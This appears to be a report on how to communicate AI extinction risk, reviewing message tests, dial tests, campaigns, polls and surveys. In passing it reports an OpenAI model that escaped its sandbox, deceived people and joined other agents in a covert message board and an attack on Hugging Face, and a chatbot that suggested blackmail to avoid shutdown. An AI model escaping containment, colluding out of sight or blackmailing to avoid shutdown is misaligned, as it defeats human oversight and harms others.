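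The best support for the Seismic result comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. According to the LessWrong post, the Lab ran a preregistered, randomised test in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then reported their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the Lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to have different groups read about different harms. If the Lab kept to that plan, extinction came last even though participants did not have to choose between harms.

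The top harm scored exactly 100, so the Lab probably scaled the index to its own results. That would make the scores relative, as in MaxDiff. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, but that figure combines readers of every harm, so it can't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often.

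The Lab's results also differ from Seismic's in that job losses came well below environmental harm, which was not among Seismic's six themes. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cites the Lab's research as showing that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, but environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. Extinction was a relatively weak message for mobilising the public in both studies, which were done in different countries, but the strongest messages differed.

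### After September 2026

Both studies took place before the Anthropic resignation and the surge of attention in September 2026. Seismic does not appear to have repeated its test since then. Now that 63% of Americans say there is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, extinction messages may well persuade more people than they did in October 2025.

The extinction messages could still rank the same, because worry about AI in everyday life has grown too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Extinction would move up the ranking only if worry about it had grown more than worry about the other themes.

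Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would also help explain why people ranked extinction last. If they thought it improbable, months of public warnings from inside the industry should have improved its position. If they were avoiding thoughts of death, the warnings would have given them little reason to change their minds.

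## Starting with present harms and ending with extinction: dial tests of 2026

In Seismic's message test, jobs and children did best and extinction came last, which was awkward for campaigners whose main concern is extinction. They could still talk about all three by starting with jobs and children and working up to extinction. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, tried scripts of this kind on small groups in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends the sequence to people who argue for AI safety rules. Several prominent campaigns open with extinction instead.

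### How a dial test works

In a dial test, people watch or listen to a message and turn a hand-held dial to show what they think of it from moment to moment. *Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Participants sit together, typically in groups of about 25 or fewer, and practise on an unrelated clip. They set their dials to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, then turn them throughout the message to answer a single question, such as how much they trust the speaker. A computer records every dial at short intervals, often every second, and plots the group's average as a line that researchers can compare with the script.

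The line shows which sentences made people respond better or worse, which they might not remember correctly in a questionnaire afterwards. It does not show why they responded that way. In one study of a Texas Farm Bureau video, for example, many participants trusted an older man because he reminded them of their grandfather. To learn such reasons, researchers often add a discussion or written questions.

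A dial records one quality at a time, so people rating how convincing a message is can't also rate how frightening it is. Turning the dial distracts them from the message, and they tire of doing it. Lawson and colleagues say the ideal video lasts between 30 seconds and three minutes. They add that few studies have checked whether dial measurements are reliable, and that the results may not hold outside the laboratory.

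Dial readings are especially hard to interpret when the question is about order, because a reading in the third minute reflects everything people heard in the first two. If a passage on catastrophe scores well after a passage on jobs, the jobs passage may have prepared the audience, or the catastrophe passage might have scored just as well on its own. If the catastrophe passage scores badly, people may be tired.

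### What Engagious found

Engagious held one round of tests on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It concluded that one storyline works with all four audiences:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), hacked other organisations and engaged in deception.
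3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and finally AI itself as a threat.
4. Government action: six policies, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The storyline ends with remedies, so some of its appeal may come from offering hope after fear rather than from the order in which it presents the dangers.

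Engagious chose the order before testing it. It expected that a speaker would have to earn credibility by addressing people's current worries before raising the subject of catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. But the script failed to make catastrophe plausible. Its main evidence was warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

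Between the two rounds, the full extent of the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and future dangers that people had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed real.

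The story may well explain the improvement, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The first script claimed that AI is making people dumber, which participants rejected because they did not think it was making them dumber. The second claimed that AI is dehumanising, and this scored much better, especially with liberals. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Speakers may seem more honest when they concede that a claim sounds far-fetched, whatever example follows.

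Engagious reports no group that heard about catastrophe before present harms. The second round changed the script's content but kept the overall progression from current problems to future ones. The tests support using a real incident to make catastrophe believable, but they did not compare the recommended order with any other.

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script from the opposing side, which did badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious does not report whether people heard this script before or after the one about safety. If they heard it second, half an hour of talk about hacking and lost jobs could have made them more skeptical of it.

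The summary gives no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't tell how large a "sizable" effect is. With groups of the usual size, chance can produce large differences. Suppose 25 people rate a passage in July, another 25 rate its replacement in August, and individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 25 points. Chance alone could put the two averages as much as 14 points apart. Comparisons between one minute and the next are more precise because the same people give both ratings, but they can't show how a different group would have reacted to a different script.

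Focus groups are better at explaining a reaction than at measuring how common it is. Engagious learned, for example, that conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the dangers, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the measures but expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. A campaigner could use these reactions to write a better script without knowing how common they are among voters.

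### Campaigns that open with extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In 2024 its communications manager explained why it had rejected advice to be more diplomatic. The main reason was that MIRI thinks its demands are so large that only the full message could persuade anyone to meet them. The manager also argued that audiences are tired of ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Many other organisations already put out a milder message, the manager added, even though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, and this leaves room for somebody to be candid. MIRI accepted that, in the short term, some people would discount what it said or stop inviting it.

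MIRI and Engagious have partly different aims. Participants in the dial tests supported incident reports and a kill switch without believing in a catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need the extinction argument. A worldwide shutdown is much harder to justify by pointing to job losses or privacy, so the order of arguments that wins the most support for incident reports and a kill switch could be a poor way to win support for a shutdown.

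MIRI's best-known message is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues predict that such a stark statement will catch people's attention, but that most of them will then dismiss it to protect themselves from thoughts of death. They base this on terror management theory, whose experimental support is disputed. The book did reach the New York Times bestseller list, but MIRI (2026) thanked its own community for helping to get it there, so some buyers already agreed with its message. Sales also don't measure how many of the other readers changed their minds.

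MIRI expects newcomers to come across its message on a talk show or social media, look it up, and then find the reasons in a book or on a website, so the slogan doesn't have to persuade anyone by itself. This plan depends on how many people look it up. MIRI admitted in 2024 that it found the effectiveness of its channels hard to measure, and asked supporters to report what happened when they shared its material.

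In November 2026 MIRI launched *Do not accept*, a campaign with a film and a website that imitates terms and conditions. According to the site, AI companies have signed the public up to five terms:

1. Their AIs are already escaping human control.
2. Nobody understands how these systems work.
3. The companies keep breaking their safety commitments.
4. AI will very likely kill everyone.
5. The companies can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

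The website leads up to extinction, much as Engagious recommends, and opens with the same incident. It cites a Reuters report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up their own message board, and that around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main difference is that none of the five terms concerns jobs or children.

The film is closer to a bare conclusion. LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that it declares superintelligence a threat to "everything we love" without explaining why. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than any human. rcc had no objection to emotion as such, but said the film makes viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. Viewers have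 to visit the website for the argument, and rcc doubted that someone new to the subject would, just as few people would look up a campaign whose advertisement said only that scientists were trying to kill them.

Two other users defended the film. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the arguments. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because an issue with no advertisements seems like one few people care about. He also thought the connection was intuitive, since people can see the danger in building something smarter than themselves that doesn't always do what they want. The user rcc thought this overestimated the public, whose idea of AI comes largely from bad helpdesk chatbots.

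None of the three had data on viewers. The dial tests give rcc some support, because a script that relied on executives' warnings left conservatives unconvinced and a script with a concrete incident did better. They also suggest that Biddulph was right about films as a reference point, though participants mentioned *Terminator* only after hearing about a real attack and hearing a script that itself mentioned Hollywood.

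ControlAI, a British non-profit, also leads with extinction. The home page of its *Superintelligent AI* begins with experts who put the risk "on par with nuclear war". ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says the public is largely unaware of the danger and gets much of its information from online creators. The group therefore pays creators to make videos about it, with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science series SciShow drew 1.8 million.

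The partnerships brought ControlAI a much larger audience, but views don't measure belief. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the original research paper. It then got 10 million views. The new title probably attracted many more clicks, but the view count doesn't show whether those viewers ended up more worried than the few who had clicked on "blackmail".

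A conversation may be the best setting for starting with extinction. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the non-profit Palisade Research, told a gathering of online creators in Berkeley that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports and says, "I think we might all die," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They ask him to explain, so he can give his reasons to people who have asked for them, whereas viewers of a 30-second film can't ask questions. Ladish was describing his own successes, though, and a stranger who found him alarming might have been too polite to say so.

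### When the first message wins and when the last one does

Psychologists have studied the order of arguments since at least the 1940s without finding that one position is generally more persuasive. *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia article, describes the work of Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who published *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* in 1957. Many studies found that the first set of arguments had more influence, others found that the last did, and some found no difference.

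Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing could explain part of this disagreement. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporiser, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another (LibreTexts, *Primacy and Recency Effects*). Participants received the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their verdict either right after the second block or a week later.

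| Gap between the two sides | Time of verdict | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Immediately | Neither |
| None | A week later | The first |
| A week | Immediately | The last |
| A week | A week later | Neither |

Forgetting explains the third row, because people gave their verdict a week after hearing the first side and right after hearing the second. In the second row, they had heard both sides about equally long before the verdict, so any advantage from making the first impression could show. These results suggest that the first speaker has the advantage in an AI risk debate if both speakers appear on the same evening and the audience votes on a related question the next week. If a newspaper prints a warning in one issue and a rebuttal a week later, readers who answer a poll on the day of the rebuttal should lean towards it.

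Later research on political messages mostly agrees about the effect of a long gap between messages. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments with competing frames, which are messages that emphasise opposite considerations about the same policy. The frames tended to cancel out when people received both at once, but when they came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who carefully formed a judgement as the information came in tended instead to stay with the earlier message.

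*What a Difference a Day Made?*, a University of Amsterdam study with 1,324 participants, also found that the later of two competing news frames had the stronger effect. Repeating a frame strengthened its influence on opinion, especially when the second exposure came soon after the first. Going first or last may therefore matter less to a campaign that can repeat its message.

This research applies much better to an argument and its rebuttal than to jobs and extinction. The plaintiff and the defendant wanted opposite verdicts, but passages about lost jobs and extinction both count against AI. Engagious theorizes that the first subject makes the speaker credible on the second, an effect that has little to do with forgetting. The first subject could also weaken the second. Someone who has just heard that AI might kill everyone may find job losses trivial, or may decide that the speaker exaggerates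 and distrust the figures on jobs too. The court experiment can't show which of these effects is larger.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need two passages of equal length, one on present harms and one that sets out the extinction argument with its premises. Each participant would read both in random order. Neither passage could contain a phrase like "worse still", which makes sense only in whichever passage comes second. An incident such as the Hugging Face attack would have to stay in the same passage for both groups, or the experiment would repeat the problem with Engagious's second round.

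Participants would then give their probability of an AI catastrophe, their level of worry, their support for particular policies and their trust in the writer. Researchers would ask again some weeks later. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that most framing research measures opinion only once, although real policy debates last much longer. The delay matters because persuasion usually fades. The psychologist Pratkanis calls decay the most common pattern, although he studied the rarer "sleeper effect", in which a message gains influence with time. An advantage for one order that disappeared within a month would help a campaign little unless it led people to act before then.

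The experiment would have to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations, using the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 3,140 altogether.

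| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

If people's stated probabilities of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations means that one order leaves the average 2.5 points higher than the other. An effect this small is realistic to plan for because both groups read the same material, so they should differ less than people who read a message differ from people who read nothing. With two focus groups of 25, researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more.

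Some participants would not come back for the second questionnaire. If a quarter dropped out, researchers would have to start with about 2,100 people per group to finish with 1,570. They would need fewer people if they asked for everyone's opinion beforehand and adjusted for it. With a correlation of 0.7 between the answers before and after, about 800 people per group would be enough. But people could guess the purpose of the study from the early question, so it would be safer to ask it several days in advance and among questions on other subjects.

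Testing whether the best order differs between conservatives and liberals would require a larger, more expensive study. If the effect of order differed by 0.1 standard deviations between two equally large political groups, researchers would need about 12,600 people to detect the difference, four times as many as they would need to detect an average effect of that size. Engagious's claim that one storyline works for both ideologies is therefore much harder to check than the claim that it works on average.

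The basic experiment is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third study alone. But *Messages, frames and messengers* says that nobody seems to be doing systematic research on how to communicate AI safety, though it acknowledges that it may have missed something.

Outside a study, someone who finds the opening dull or absurd stops before reaching the second passage. Even a well-run experiment would miss this effect of order, because it pays people to read to the end. Researchers could examine it by letting participants leave after the first passage without losing their payment, and counting how many stay. They would have to keep the people who left in the comparison, because otherwise an opening that drove away all the sceptics would look more persuasive than the other.

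## Adding a counterargument: the AI Impacts polls

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young found by accident that including objections to an argument that AI could cause extinction might reverse the argument's effect. Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. She and Young had written a list of ten arguments for the organisation's wiki, and they wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, the answers to their "casual little survey" were so confusing that they ran three more. They recruited about 570 Americans through the online service Positly, 500 of them for the main poll.

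### With and without counterarguments

Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated this probability again.

In the first poll, each argument had a few short counterarguments below it. For example, the "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with still greater abilities would dominate humans. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Another argument is about the danger of highly capable AI systems with harmful goals,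 and one counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. None of the counterarguments has a reply.

Of 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had just called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth polls, and estimates then rose overall. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, excluding a dummy argument used as a control.

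That is a small change. The average starting estimate was 24%, and going from 24% to 25.3% multiplies the odds by only about 1.07.

### How firm the reversal is

A sign test leaves out the people who didn't move and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.013 for a split of 21 to 7. The main poll's percentages correspond to roughly 100 people against 75, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence that people lowered their estimates after reading an argument with counterarguments is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised them after reading an argument alone, even though it comes from far fewer people.

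Neither test compares the two conditions directly. Among people who changed their answers, 75% lowered them when counterarguments were included, compared with 43% when they weren't. If Grace and Young had assigned people to the two conditions at random, a gap that large would have a p-value of about 0.003.

They didn't, though, and the polls differed in other ways. About 70% of the people who saw counterarguments changed their estimate, twice the share in the main poll. The counterarguments may have made people think again, but the way people entered their answers could also have contributed, since it had a large effect on movement. The surprising result that Grace and Young set out to explain also came from only a few dozen people, and surprising results from small samples tend to shrink when researchers repeat the study.

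### Why people might finish below where they started

Even a counterargument that completely defeats an argument should only return a listener to her starting point. If the argument triples her odds, the rebuttal should divide them by three at most. A commenter on the AI Impacts post found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the direction of the effect.

The drop may be more reasonable than it looks, because many participants had probably met some version of the argument before. Suppose a woman once put the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then heard that smarter species dominate weaker ones, which tripled her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. When she reads the same argument in the poll, she learns nothing new. The point about elephants and beetles is new to her, and if it persuades her that the argument is worthless, she should go back to 10%. Her estimate would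 fall by 15 percentage points after she read an argument for AI risk, even though she had reasoned correctly throughout.

People may also have expected a stronger argument. Someone who assumes that worried scientists have good reasons, and then reads three short premises with a flaw in them, can reasonably become less worried.

The counterarguments may also have had more influence because people read them last. Miller and Campbell's courtroom experiment gives little support to this, since neither side had an advantage when participants heard both back to back and judged immediately. But Grace and Young always put the counterarguments below the argument, so their polls can't separate the effect of the counterarguments' content from that of their position.

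### Whether a reply would restore the effect

The same commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response. The commenter wrote that this might just flip the direction again, or it might cancel any effect of the "mere existence of a counterargument" and leave the effect of the argument itself.

Psychologists have studied this question on other subjects for decades. They call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments, whether or not it refutes them. A 1999 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe found that, on average, two-sided messages were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refuted the opposing arguments, and somewhat less persuasive if they didn't. The AI Impacts list mentions opposing arguments without refuting them, so adding replies should make it more persuasive.

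O'Keefe's average effects were small, however, and a message that mentions objections without answering them usually becomes less persuasive without turning people against its conclusion. A full reversal would be unusual, which is another reason to suspect that chance exaggerated the result from the 40 participants. The AI Impacts text also differed from most messages in this research, in which an advocate raises an objection on the way to a conclusion. It was a list that ended with unanswered objections, which readers could easily take as a rejection of the argument.

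A reply may matter more later on. In a 1953 experiment, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played students a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. Some heard a version that also discussed the opposing case. Both versions worked about equally well at first, but when students heard the opposing case a week later, those who had heard the two-sided version were much more likely to keep their new opinion. A newcomer to AI risk will probably come across objections within days, so a speaker who leaves them out may gain little that lasts. (Whether honesty requires mentioning them anyway is a separate question.)

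To test the commenter's idea, researchers would randomly assign people to read an argument alone, with a counterargument, or with a counterargument and a reply. A fourth group could read the counterargument first. The groups would have to be much larger than those in the AI Impacts polls. If individual changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 1.3-point difference between two groups with 80% power requires about 2,100 people in each.

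### Which arguments raised estimates most

The table groups the texts by how much they raised participants' estimates in the main poll.

| Effect on p(doom) | Text | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands |
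| Highest | Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it |
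| Low | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so they may do great damage |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies kinds of competition that can harm everyone |
| Low | Large impacts | Anything that changes society so much brings large risks |
| Low | Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts put a substantial probability on extinction or disempowerment |

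With 500 people and eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers. If they behaved like the sample as a whole, about nine moved up and seven moved down, so a few people answering differently could change much of the ranking. Still, the order may not be random. The arguments that Grace and Young had thought worst did roughly worst, and the top three all describe familiar human processes getting out of control, with arguments about AI as a new kind of agent below them. Engagious's storyline similarly puts people who misuse AI before AI that acts on its own.

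The control text's results are harder to explain. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it discussed only music. It ranked third from the bottom for raising p(doom), above two real arguments, and third from the top for being compelling. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling they were, so they are hard to tell apart on that measure.

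Grace takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. That may be too harsh, because the claim about music is plausible. Participants could have found it convincing and still seen that it had nothing to do with extinction, which would explain both its high rating and its weak effect. In that case the ratings would be a poor measure of persuasion, but the participants would not have been confused.

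Some of them were clearly confused. One rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero, explaining that most people expect the technology to turn out well. Grace's impression is that such mismatches were more common in the first poll than in the fourth. The counterarguments may explain this, since a participant asked about "this argument" could have been rating everything on the page. Someone persuaded by the counterarguments would then give a high score and a lower probability.

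### Why expert opinion came last

Grace found the failure of the expert argument interesting because people so often use it in public to justify concern about AI. It may have failed because the experts' estimates were lower than what most participants already believed. In the list that AI Impacts published, median experts frequently give a probability of around 0.4% to 5%, and the commenter quoted the example as simply 5%. Participants' own estimates had a median of 11%.

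Suppose everyone moves a quarter of the way towards 5%. Someone at 25% falls to 20%, and someone at 1% rises to 2%. Both have given the experts the same weight, but the average falls because the sceptic started closer to 5%. Splitting the participants by their starting estimate would show whether this happened.

The pull towards 5% may be anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards any number a person has recently seen, even one from a roulette wheel. It may also be deference to people who know more, since the experts' figure is real information. The commenter suspected that participants' first answers were also inflated, reasoning that the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The result concerns only one sentence with one number in it, and other evidence on expert warnings may support a different conclusion.

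### Sliders, text boxes and buttons

Participants gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button that showed a range. People who used buttons started with substantially lower estimates. Young suggests that seeing buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable.

Answers moved the most with sliders, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. These misses should roughly cancel out in the average, but they inflate the number of people who appear to have changed their minds. People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with text boxes, which surprised Grace. Buttons should have registered the fewest changes, since someone who goes from 10% to 15% stays within the 5–25% range.

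To average the answers, AI Impacts converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. The 1–5% button becomes about 2.2% and the 5–25% button about 11.2%. If a person's real estimate rises from 4% to 6%, their recorded answer therefore rises by nine points, several times the average effect of an argument. The overall median of 11% may also come from this conversion, because few people would type that number.

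A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect of format. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and examples like lightning deaths towards tiny ones. The study changed the examples and the format together, so it can't show which mattered more.

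If Karger's result holds generally, someone who states a p(doom) of 5% might believe the probability is thousands of times smaller. Grace disputes this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that only one study has found such an extreme effect, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't. Her points are reasonable for researchers used to numbers, but less reassuring about members of the public, who gave the odd answers.

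### The dispute over the researcher surveys

AI Impacts also runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, and the expert argument relies on numbers like their headline figure of 5%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. To learn how much wording matters, they randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

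| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because people prefer round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance. Wording mattered far more when the survey asked about timing. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

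Critics thought all the versions had the same bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, participants had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

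Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She responded to the possibility of bias by pointing out that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. In her later, more detailed defence in the AI Impacts FAQ, she wrote that half the participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the figure.

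Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to a separate question about the overall effect of such machines, where the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%. The three extinction questions don't require respondents to assume the machines will exist, and the answers were about as high. His broader objection is harder to dismiss, because random assignment only shows the effect of wording within the survey's perspective, and every version names extinction and asks for a probability. A survey that first asked researchers to describe the most likely harms from AI, and then to estimate them, might get different numbers.

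Grace also concedes that it's unclear from the answers how much of the 5% is literal extinction. The questions include severe disempowerment, some participants wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and in conversation researchers seem to worry more about those other outcomes. Headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, so anyone who first saw the figure there read about a narrower outcome than the one researchers had been asked about.

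## Fear, hope and detail in articles about AI risk

AI Impacts varied which argument people read and whether objections followed it. Johanna Roniger studied tone in an experiment with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She compared writing meant to frighten readers, writing meant to reassure them, and writing meant to do one and then the other.

### Three articles and a control group

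Roniger randomly assigned people to read one of three articles or to join a control group. She wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The frightening article discussed only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

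Participants rated the risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Readers of the frightening article were a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating, and 9% of them chose the highest, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about 27 and six people, and the true increase is probably between 3 and 11 percentage points. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though most readers of the frightening article still chose a rating below 7.

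The articles differed less in their effect on support for regulation. In Roniger's study, all three increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

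Roniger also asked whether people intended to look for more information about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. The frightening and hopeful articles both strengthened these intentions slightly.

A campaigner who wants a regulator therefore seems to lose little by being hopeful, while one who wants a pause may lose some support. Raising people's perception of the risk also doesn't guarantee that they will support a policy. Roniger noted that Republicans already rated the risk higher but supported regulation less.

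### How fear and credibility pulled in opposite directions

Participants who read an article also reported which emotions they had felt and how credible they found it. Roniger used their answers in a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a message among the routes by which it may have worked. The usual calculation for each route is:

indirect effect = article's effect on the feeling × the feeling's association with the final answer

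In an invented example, the frightening article leaves readers 1.5 points more afraid than the hopeful one, and each point of fear goes with 0.4 points of perceived risk, so fear adds 0.6 points. Readers also find the frightening article 0.5 points less credible, and each point of credibility goes with 0.4 points of perceived risk, so lower credibility subtracts 0.2. Perceived risk is still 0.4 points higher with the frightening article.

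Roniger's results followed this pattern. The frightening article raised perceived risk mainly by making readers afraid, but they found it less credible, which partly offset the increase. Frightened readers were more likely to support regulation. Even so, the hopeful article won at least as much support, partly because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Support for the pause rose with fear and fell with hope.

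This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because Roniger randomly assigned which article people read but not how they reacted to it. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous would probably find any of the articles more frightening and more credible. Fear, credibility and perceived risk would then be correlated even if none of them caused the others.

### One article for each tone

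Roniger asked readers to treat her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to do it. She wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analyses.

Another researcher pointed out that each tone was represented by a single article, so some other property of the articles might explain the results. Roniger agreed that there were certainly other differences, and said this was why she had measured emotions as well. Recruiting more participants would not solve the problem. If *m* is the number of articles per tone and *n* the number of readers per tone, the uncertainty in the gap between two tones is:

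variance of the gap = 2 × (variance between articles ÷ *m* + variance between readers ÷ *n*)

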